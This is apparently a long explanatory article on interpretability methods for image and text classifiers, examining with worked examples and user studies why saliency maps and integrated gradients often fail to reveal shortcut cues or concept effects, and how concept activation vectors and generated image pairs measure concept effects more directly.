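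Another example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several research groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed when tested in new hospitals. The false cues included the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, other annotations and the borders of the image, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, which produce new images, in addition to maps.

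A copyright tag and a letter on an X-ray are both small, visible marks in one place, so anyone who sees a map highlight one can tell that it has nothing to do with horses or lungs. The highlight is only a reason to suspect that the network uses the mark, because maps can also highlight marks that a network ignores. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM and gradient maps both highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The gradient maps, which are finer, also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The researchers describe this only as a possible sign of shortcuts.

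### The caption experiment

In their 2017 paper on concepts, Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a map which of two cues a network relies on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They then trained four networks on these pictures, each with a different share of random captions, from none to all. A correct caption for a cab was the word "cab", while a random one could be a word such as "rabbit".

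Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. A drop in accuracy meant that the network had relied on the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, even the one trained with captions that were always right. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption, and networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate without them.

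Kim and colleagues then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used maps from two networks, one trained with no random captions and one trained with only random captions. Each person did six tasks for one network, one task for each combination of the three classes and two methods, IG and SmoothGrad. In each task, the person saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a 10-point scale. They also rated their confidence on a 5-point scale.

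People using the maps identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they saw no significant difference between the two cues or rated the wrong one higher. For the cab network trained with perfect captions, for example, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. Adding a map from the other method wouldn't have helped, because whenever one method led people to the right cue, the other did not. People's confidence didn't indicate whether they were right, since they were highly confident in about the same share of right and wrong answers.

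The test without captions gives the right answer only approximately. A network that recognises cabs without a caption may still respond to one when it is there, so a map that highlights the caption isn't necessarily wrong. But people had to judge which cue mattered more, and they couldn't tell from the maps. One possible reason is that letters have sharp edges, which can stand out in a map even when the network's weights are random.

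### Which faults the maps revealed

Networks can have faults other than relying on a false cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately created four kinds of fault and examined the maps from 15 attribution methods.

The false cue was the background. In the training set, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network matched 97% of the backgrounds to the right animal with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the cue. Most of the maps highlighted the background. Compared with an ideal map that marks only the background, the plain gradient had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.62 and IG had 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did very well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, scored below 0.08. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second, more lenient reference,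 but that reference was partly made from the method's own map of the background, so high agreement was likely.

The maps did not reveal wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of the labels swapped, then compared its maps of mislabelled pictures with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, also failed to reveal that a network's upper layers had random weights, as they had in the earlier randomization tests.

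The last fault was giving a network pictures of a kind it wasn't trained on. For pictures of clothing, IG maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits looked similar (SSIM of 0.69), although their pixel rankings were unrelated (rank correlation of about zero). A person judging by eye could therefore miss that the wrong network was in use.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the network's predicted breeds and the maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the networks:

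| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With IG maps, people gave the network that relied on the background the same median rating as the one without a fault. With the other two methods, its ratings were lower, but opinions varied widely and some people still recommended it. Yet with each of the three methods, most people noticed the problem and reported that this network's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected.

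People rejected the networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Checking the labels is a poor way to find a false cue, because a network that relies on one can give correct labels as long as the cue is present. Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people know something about dogs, and it is unclear whether they would rely on the labels as much in an unfamiliar task.

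### When nobody has named the cue

An engineer who receives a trained network usually doesn't know which false cue to look for, or whether there is one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with networks that judged bone age from X-rays of children's hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, or recognised dog breeds. As a false cue, the researchers gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

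They first looked at pictures with the tag, which a person might do after starting to suspect it. An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag marks only the tag. The table gives the SSIM between this ideal map and the actual maps, for networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not:

| Task | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
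| Bone age | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps of networks that ignored the tag often matched the ideal map almost as well as those of networks that relied on it, and for the plain gradient on dogs they matched it better. The first row of each pair, read alone, therefore makes the maps look more useful than they are. Someone who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the network relies on it. The results for the stripes were similar. With the blurred background, which isn't an object that a person can notice in a map, none of the methods reliably indicated the cue, even when it was known.

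Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of such pictures from networks with and without the fault, and concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. Their measurements are less clear, because the SSIM for the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39. That is only weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But two sound networks may also give different maps, and the engineer usually has no second network for comparison.

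*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues, and proposes a way to measure how well any kind of explanation does this. Even if the maps contain information about a cue, people still have to be able to interpret it.

The 2022 study tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. In both groups, the median recommendation for networks that relied on a cue was 4 out of 5 when people saw only the predictions, and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps lowered the ratings, but not enough for people to reject a faulty network. The median fell to 2, a rejection, only among people who had been warned and used concept activation vectors, a method that a later section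 describes.

### What newer user studies measure

Some recent studies ask people for their opinion of a map instead of testing what they learn from it. In the 2026 experiment by Bhusal and colleagues, the 65 students, who had at least a year of experience in computer vision, rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." They didn't know which network had produced each map. Such ratings are a reasonable way to compare how maps look, but people may trust a misleading map. In the caption experiment, they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

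*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a stricter test, for models that highlight whatever a text prompt names. The 200 participants, from 21 countries, looked at maps of photographs that contained at least two different objects. They had to work out which object each map was for without seeing the prompt, and learned the answer only afterwards. Identifying a map's target is easier than working out why a network chose a label.

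Tests of these maps also need a good control. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 participants, including a scenario about finding biases. One group received explanations while learning about a classifier, and another received none. A third group received a map that showed only what stands out in the photograph and contained no information about the classifier. If maps of the classifier help no more than this one, people have learned about the photograph and not about the classifier.

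### Comparisons with radiologists

In medicine, researchers often compare maps with expert judgement. In October 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and others published a comparison of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Radiologists outlined each finding pixel by pixel, and further readings by radiologists provided a human benchmark. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which a map's most representative point fell inside the outline. The maps fell short of the human benchmark, and Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports the study as a warning against relying on them yet. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) applies the same outlines and benchmark to language models that also accept images.

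Poor overlap with radiologists' markings is a problem for a doctor who wants a map to point to the disease. It is weaker evidence about how well maps find false cues, because the network may be causing the poor overlap instead of the map. The markings also have weaknesses. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports that in ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection, a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing a keyword from the patient's report.

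Other comparisons were more favourable. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* cites a tuberculosis study in which 77% of 13 physicians made more accurate diagnoses with visual explanations than without. A map can help a doctor by drawing attention to a suspicious area, even if it does not show what the network used. Neither result shows whether doctors would notice that a network relies on the hospital's tag.

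### Changing the cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a network relied on a cue without using maps. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured what percentage of predictions switched to the class associated with it. If more than 85% switched, they treated the network as relying on the cue. A sound network had to stay below 10% for every cue and every class. Suppose a network assigns none of 200 untagged hand X-rays to the class that had the tag in training. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to that class, the score is 90%, so the network relies on the tag.

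Once someone suspects a particular cue, changing it and checking the network's output is better evidence than any map, because this also works for the blur, which the maps failed to reveal. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. The horse tag, for example, is easy to test by pasting it into a picture of a car and checking whether the horse score rises.

A map can suggest which cue to test. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing pictures that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class associated with that cue. A map of the same X-ray for another class may not highlight the tag, even if the network relies on it.

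Cues spread across an image are harder to find and remove. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) scores regions of an image by how much they contribute to a shortcut. In photographs of faces, where the shortcut was gender, the lower part of the face stood out. When the link between gender and the label was weaker, the hair stood out more. The scores for chest X-rays were much less concentrated, which the researchers attribute to the cues being diffuse. Such a map would give a radiologist little indication of what to change.

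Methods of this kind compare a classifier's attributions with those of a second network trained to predict the suspected attribute, so someone has to name the attribute first. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tries to avoid that requirement. It groups maps of the regions that contribute to shortcuts, since different pictures may contain different cues, and then intervenes on those regions inside the trained network to see whether performance changes. The intervention can show that a region matters, but a person still has to work out what in that region the network responds to.

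## Why a map of input features does not give the effect of a concept

A map can pass every test described so far and highlight exactly the pixels that the zebra score depends on, and still not show what the score would be if the animal had no stripes.

### One region, many properties

An attribution gives each pixel value one number, but the same pixel can be part of a colour, a texture and an outline. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show this with a photograph of a northern flicker, an American woodpecker. The map for the correct label highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the network used their colour, shape or both. Across species, the maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body. Two species can therefore have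 similar maps, although the network must use some difference between them to tell them apart.

A saliency map also doesn't show how the size of a feature affects the output. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which presents a method for altering one property of a picture at a time, uses the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. A map may highlight a cat's eyes, but it doesn't show whether larger pupils would raise or lower the cat score. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes the same criticism for colour, pattern and texture.

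*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this matters to people who use maps. Its experiments, which *Sparks of Explainability* also reports, had 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's labels and, in most groups, a map for each picture. They then predicted the network's labels for seven new pictures without maps. The scores below compare the accuracy of people who saw maps, over all three rounds, with that of people who never saw one, so a score of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

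| Task | Gradient | IG | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a network that relies on the background | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Of these three methods, only Grad-CAM helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and only the gradient and IG helped significantly with the leaves. None of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested helped with the foxes.

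Colin and colleagues argue that snow and grass look different, so a person who knows that the network uses the background can guess the rest. The ears of two kinds of fox look much alike, and a map that highlights them doesn't show whether their width or their pointed tips mattered. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. This is only a correlation over three tasks, which also differ in other ways, but it fits the explanation well. Neither deletion scores nor the visual complexity of the maps explained why the maps failed on the foxes.

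Researchers can test which property matters by changing the properties themselves. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) re-examines the well-known claim that image networks rely mainly on texture. The researchers altered pictures to suppress shape, texture or colour, and found that the networks relied strongly on local shape instead. They acknowledge that suppression weakens a property but does not fully remove it. A map could hardly have settled the dispute, because a patch of zebra skin contains both the texture and the edges of the stripes.

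### Concepts without a location

Some concepts, such as "night time" and "brightness above some threshold" (both examples from Goyal and colleagues), have no particular location in the input. Suppose a network's daytime score is the average of the n pixel values in a greyscale photograph. With a black baseline, IG attributes xᵢ/n to each pixel, so the map is a scaled copy of the photograph. If a zebra's white stripes are the brightest part of the photograph, they are also the brightest part of the map. A viewer might then conclude that the network recognises daytime by the stripes, even though the score gives every pixel equal weight.

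If a network outputs the average brightness of a picture's n pixels, the plain gradient is 1/n at every pixel, so the map is uniform. But a uniform map doesn't show that overall brightness affects the score. Suppose another network subtracts the average of the right half of the picture from the average of the left half. Its absolute gradients are also the same everywhere, yet brightening the whole picture evenly doesn't change its score.

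The effect of an object's absence is even harder to show on a map. Suppose a network's score for "empty road" is 1 − ReLU(d), where d is the evidence for a car and is negative when there is none. For a photograph of an empty road, the score is 1 and the gradient is zero at every pixel. If d is also negative for the black baseline and for every darkened copy between it and the photograph, all the IG attributions are zero too. They satisfy completeness, because the baseline and the photograph both score 1. But the photograph scores 1 only because there is no car on the road, and adding one would lower the score.

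In text, a concept may be spread over many words. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, distinguishes scores for single words or pieces of words from explanations in terms of concepts, which a text may express only implicitly. In a CV, for example, the phrase "led a team of surgeons" indicates experience, education and profession at once. Adding up the scores of its words gives one number, with no way to divide it among the three concepts.

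Maps also influence which properties people think of. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw maps more often mentioned legs, tails and bellies as reasons for a label, while those without maps more often mentioned colour and background. Those without maps weren't necessarily right, since people may blame brightness out of habit even when it isn't the main cause of an error. The paper suggests supplementing maps with measures of the whole picture, such as brightness and contrast.

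### Compared with what?

A question about a concept needs an alternative. "What if the patch weren't red?" has no definite answer until someone chooses another colour.

Suppose the input is a single patch with a red value r = 1 and a green value g = 0. One model computes r + g and another computes r − g, so both output 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients attributes 1 to red in both models, because r rises from 0 to 1 along the path and its gradient is always 1. It attributes 0 to green, because g is 0 in both the patch and the baseline. The gradients with respect to (r, g) are (1, 1) for the first model and (1, −1) for the second, so a saliency map that displays absolute values is the same for both.

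| Model | IG from black | Absolute gradient | Change if the patch turns black | Change if the patch turns green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + g | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| r − g | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 | −2 |

A green patch has r = 0 and g = 1. The first model still outputs 1, because it responds equally to both colours. The second outputs −1. These two maps alone don't show which model gives the same output for both colours and which one reverses the sign.

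IG's attributions correctly add up to the difference between the model's output for a red patch and its output for a black one, which is 1 for both models, but the person asked about green.

A different standard baseline doesn't solve this. With a grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the attributions for a red patch are (0.5, −0.5) for r + g and (0.5, 0.5) for r − g. They now differ, but they add up to the difference in output between a red patch and a grey one, which is 0 for r + g and 1 for r − g. For r − g, the difference between red and green is 2.

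For a photograph, the usual baseline is a black image, which is even further from the alternative people have in mind. *Explaining in Style* points out that an arbitrary picture of a dog is a poor comparison for a picture of a cat, because nearly everything differs between them. A black image is a poor comparison for the zebra photograph for the same reason, since it removes the grass, the light and the whole animal along with the stripes.

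### Defining the concept effect

The formula given earlier for the concept effect applies to a single input. To define an average over many images, Goyal and colleagues start with a model of how images arise:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

The function h produces a combination of concepts, such as a zebra, stripes and a savannah. The function g then turns these concepts into an image I. The two ε terms stand for everything else that varies, such as the camera angle. An intervention on C₀ sets it to a chosen value after h has produced the combination, leaves the other concepts as they are, and lets g make the image. If f is the classifier's output, the effect of a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0) is

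E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

For a concept with more than two values, such as colour, Goyal and colleagues define the effect for a pair of values, so it is clear which alternative a value is compared with.

It is tempting to compare existing images that have the concept with images that lack it. This is called conditioning, and its formula has no "do":

E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0]

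The two formulas can give very different results. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and the researchers varied how often each colour occurred in each class. They had drawn the bars themselves, so they could switch the colour of every test bar without changing its position or width, and measure the true effect of colour on the networks' output.

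| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | Concept effect of colour | Result of conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour, but conditioning still gave 0.21. If half of all bars are horizontal, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A network that recognises every bar's direction without using colour will therefore output "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars, which accounts for most of the 0.21. The other networks did use colour, but conditioning greatly overstated how much.

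A similar error can affect methods that name concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that also outputs the concepts it detects. It may output "has red plumage" for every cardinal although its prediction depends on the crest. The explanation looks right because cardinals do have red plumage, but recolouring the bird would not change the prediction.

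### The missing causal model

The chain rule shows what a gradient map lacks. If a concept C can change gradually, such as the darkness of the stripes, the score changes with it at the rate

dS/dC = Σᵢ ∂S/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dC

Backpropagation computes how the score responds to each pixel value. Calculating the effect of a concept also requires knowing how each pixel value responds to the concept. That depends on animals, light and cameras, and the classifier's gradients don't contain this information. If the concept is either present or absent, the calculation instead requires the entire photograph with the concept added or removed.

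The causal knowledge missing from saliency methods, including IG, is how a concept affects the pixels. Rountree and colleagues describe these methods as generally correlational, and Sarpong and Commey reach a similar verdict, but that judgment is too strict when applied to pixels.

Suppose a model scores CVs by 2x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a degree and x₂ is 1 if they have held a senior job. An applicant with both scores 5. The gradient is (2, 3), and with a baseline of (0, 0) the integrated gradients attributions are also (2, 3). What would this applicant's score have been without the degree?

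If the employer would have given this person the senior job without the degree, the score would have been 3, so the effect of removing the degree is −2. If the employer hired only graduates, the applicant would have had neither the degree nor the job, and the score would have been 0, so the effect is −5. The model and its map are the same in both cases, so we need to know how the employer chose people for the job to decide between −2 and −5.

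Researchers treat such consequences differently. Goyal and colleagues change one concept and keep all the others fixed, which gives −2 in both cases. Toker and colleagues write down a causal graph of which concepts influence which others. They change one concept, keep the random circumstances fixed, and let the change spread through the graph. A language model then writes the new text, and they run the model they want to explain on it. If the graph includes the employer's rule, this gives −5.

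An auditor who wants to know how the model treats a line about a degree needs −2, while someone who wants to know how this applicant would have fared without the degree needs −5. The concept effect, as defined here, includes the consequences of the change, so it is −5 when the degree led to the job.

Sometimes a concept cannot change alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this for concepts that exclude each other. In one of their experiments, on a simulated racing car, Rountree and colleagues use the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", exactly one of which applies at any moment. Removing "left" therefore means replacing it with "right" or "straight".

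The effect also depends on the process that generates the image. Pasting the same cut-out car into every street scene is simple, and researchers can do it exactly, but in real streets, cars come with shadows, reflections and other traffic. Goyal and colleagues therefore include this process, g, in their definition of the effect, and say that nobody has a good understanding of the complete causal graph behind natural images. This is a problem for every method that estimates concept effects, including those in the next section, and gradient maps avoid it only because they do not estimate these effects.

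### Adding up a region

A concept such as stripes can occupy a region even if no single pixel carries it, but adding up the attributions in that region does not generally give the concept's effect. As with single features, the IG attributions in the region add up to the drop in score from replacing it with the baseline only if the model is a sum of one function of the region and another of everything else. Even then, with a black baseline, the total over the zebra's flank gives the effect of painting the flank black, not of giving the zebra a plain coat. In the patch example, the region is the whole input, and the total is 1 for both models.

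If the region interacts with the rest of the picture, the sum of its attributions may not even give the effect of painting it black. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) discusses a map of a chihuahua that highlights the eyes and the nose. The map doesn't show whether the eyes alone would be enough, or whether the nose would matter without them. Suppose the score is min(1, e + n), where e and n are the evidence from the eyes and the nose and both equal 1. Starting from zero, the score rises until e and n each reach 0.5 and then stays at 1, so IG gives each of them 0.5. Removing the nose doesn't change the score if the eyes are present but lowers it from 1 to 0 if they are already gone, and the attribution of 0.5 matches neither effect.

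Bilodeau and colleagues also extend their impossibility theorem from single features to groups of features, so grouping pixels doesn't escape it.

### Keeping the signs

Another reply is that the two patch models looked alike only because the map showed absolute values. Their signed gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Turning the patch green lowers r by 1 and raises g by 1, so the gradients predict changes of −1 + 1 = 0 and −1 − 1 = −2, both of which are exactly right.

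They are right because both models are linear. Consider a third model:

r + g − 2 ReLU(2g − 1)

At the red patch, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the third model's output is 1 and its signed gradient is (1, 1), the same as for r + g. The IG attributions from black are also the same, (1, 0), because g stays at 0 between the black patch and the red one, and the two models have the same gradient at every point on that path. But when the patch turns green, the ReLU outputs 1 and the third model's output drops to −1, a change of −2, while the change predicted from the gradient is 0.

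Even all the signed gradients that IG used would not be enough to tell these two models apart. The models differ only when g is above 0.5, and g never gets that high on the path from black to red.

### Using the edited input as the baseline

If the wrong alternative is the problem, it seems natural to use the right one as the baseline. For the red patch this is the green patch, and for the zebra it is a photograph of the same animal without stripes. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions add up to the correct difference:

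| Model | Output for red | Output for green | IG from green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + g | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| r − g | 1 | −1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| r + g − 2 ReLU(2g − 1) | 1 | −1 | (1, 1) | 2 |

The totals equal the concept effects with the opposite sign, because IG subtracts the output at the baseline from the output at the input. The third model no longer looks like the first.

However, the second and third columns already contain the answer, and the person only had to run each model on the red patch and the green patch to get it. IG takes many more runs to reach the same total. It also requires the edited input, and for a photograph, producing that input is the hard part.

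The individual attributions may still be useful. Pixels that the edit didn't change get an attribution of zero, so if the map from the stripeless zebra shows large attributions in the grass, the editing program must have altered the grass too, and the network responded to it. The total then isn't the effect of the stripes alone. The map can also suggest whether the flank or the legs contributed more to the difference. But the path now runs through pictures of a zebra with half-faded stripes, and another path could divide the same total differently.

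### When a map is enough

We can use a map to work out the effect of a concept if we know how the concept changes the input and the model is simple enough. In a linear model, dividing a feature's IG attribution by its difference from the baseline gives its weight, and we can use the weights to calculate the effect of any change to the input. This doesn't work for a feature that equals its baseline value, because its attribution is zero whatever its weight, which is why the two linear patch models had the same IG map.

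The plain gradient's reliability for very small changes extends to concepts that have no location. If every pixel value rises by a small amount δ, the score changes by about

δ × Σᵢ ∂S/∂xᵢ

The sum of the signed gradients predicts how the network's output changes when a photograph is made very slightly brighter. A saliency map that shows only the size of each gradient doesn't give this sum. Even with the signs, the sum doesn't predict how the output would change if the photograph were taken at night.

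IG gives a concept's effect directly when the concept is itself an input feature, the baseline is the alternative the person asking has in mind, and the feature neither interacts with other features nor causes them to change. These conditions might hold for savings in a model that scores loan applications, if the question is what the score would be with no savings. They might hold approximately for a small mark on the black margin of a photograph, because the black baseline matches how that part of the picture would look without the mark.

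Sometimes a person needs only the location. The maps of huskies and wolves helped people predict a network's labels because the background was either snow or grass. A location alone can also suggest a cue to test.

Some maps can fail to show even which part of an image mattered, as in the caption experiment. Achtibat and colleagues also asked people whether a thick black border around a picture had influenced a network's prediction. With IG maps, people answered correctly in 54% of the cases where it had and 50% of those where it hadn't, yet they were more confident than people who used any other method. If the baseline was black, IG could not have highlighted the border.

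## Measuring the effect of a concept directly

Summing the attributions to pixels or words doesn't give the effect of a concept, so researchers have also developed methods that start from the concept itself. The least direct only examine how a network's hidden layers respond to examples of the concept. The more direct ones produce an input in which the concept is different and run the network again.

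### Concept activation vectors

In a 2017 paper, Kim and colleagues let people define a concept by examples. For "striped", someone collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then runs both sets through the trained network. At a chosen hidden layer, each photograph produces a list of activations, the outputs of the layer's units. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. The *concept activation vector* v has length 1 and is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

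The next step is to find out whether the zebra score rises in that direction. If f(x) is the list of activations for photograph x, and h computes the zebra score from those activations, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Like a saliency map, S(x) is computed from a gradient, but the gradient is taken with respect to a hidden layer's activations, and the result is one number per photograph. The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

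Suppose a layer has only two units. The activations for striped things cluster around (5, 4) and those for random photographs around (1, 1), and both clusters spread equally in all directions. The best boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the centres, so v points along (4, 3), which is (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. For four zebra photographs, the calculation might be:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S |
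|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A vector fitted to meaningless examples can also get a high score. If the gradients are similar for all zebra photographs, almost any direction gives the same sign for all of them, so the score is close to 0 or 1 by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, this test removed "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

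The method needs few examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search and found that "arms" mattered more to a network's dumbbell label than the other concepts they tried. In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched the cue each network actually used. Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of lesion more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that lesion less weight.

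The method also takes little computation, because linear classifiers are quick to fit and one backward pass per zebra photograph is enough for all 500 vectors. But it requires access to the network's hidden layers.

### What a TCAV score leaves out

The TCAV score counts only the signs of S(x), so a concept that barely changes the zebra score can get the same TCAV score as one that changes it a lot. S(x) also describes only the effect of a very small step in the hidden layer. If the zebra score is saturated, S(x) is zero, and the photograph counts as one where stripes don't help.

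Correlated concepts cause a more serious problem. In the example above, suppose the first unit responds to stripes and the second to fur. Most of the striped examples show animals, so they average 4 on the fur unit, compared with 1 for the random photographs. The vector (0.8, 0.6) therefore points partly towards fur. If the network's zebra score is just the output of the fur unit, its gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph, so S is always 0.6 and the TCAV score is 1, yet changing the stripes alone has no effect on the zebra score. Repeating the procedure with new random photographs doesn't reveal the error, because the striped examples still mostly show animals.

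Goyal and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a trained network. In their pictures of red and green bars, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, and switching a bar's colour didn't change the output, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

One precaution is to choose examples that differ only in the concept. Kim and colleagues also fit vectors that separate one concept from related ones, such as striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, which helps if all the examples share the same surroundings. Researchers can also check a vector by sorting new pictures by how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEO examples showed people in suits.

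### Generated pairs of images

Goyal and colleagues could add or remove a concept exactly in pictures they had made themselves. For other pictures, they trained a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training data. Its decoder, the half that turns a short code back into an image, also receives the class label and the value of the concept. The decoder uses the same code twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent, to produce a pair of images that should differ only in the concept. The average difference in the classifier's output over many random codes estimates the concept effect.

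A second version starts from a real photograph. It computes the photograph's code, decodes it with the concept switched, and compares the classifier's outputs for the photograph and the new image. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish men from women on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier gave one photograph of a person with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman", and the generated version without glasses 0.40, so the estimated effect of the glasses was 0.48.

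They tested both versions on photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an unrelated object pasted in. They varied how often the object appeared in each class and trained a new classifier each time. Because they had pasted the object in, they knew its true effect on the "bathroom" output:

| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | True effect | Random generated pairs | Altered photographs | Conditioning | TCAV score |
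|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Conditioning overstated the effect every time, as it had for the coloured bars. The random pairs came much closer to the true effect. The altered photographs gave only about half of it when the object was strongly tied to one class. The TCAV scores can't be compared directly with these effects, because they don't estimate a change in probability and their neutral value is 0.5. But they were above 0.9 both for an effect of 0.33 and for one twice as large.

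The autoencoder needs a concept label for every training image and takes substantial work to train. It can also learn the same correlations as the classifier. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, the decoder may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, and the estimate will then include the effect of the car.

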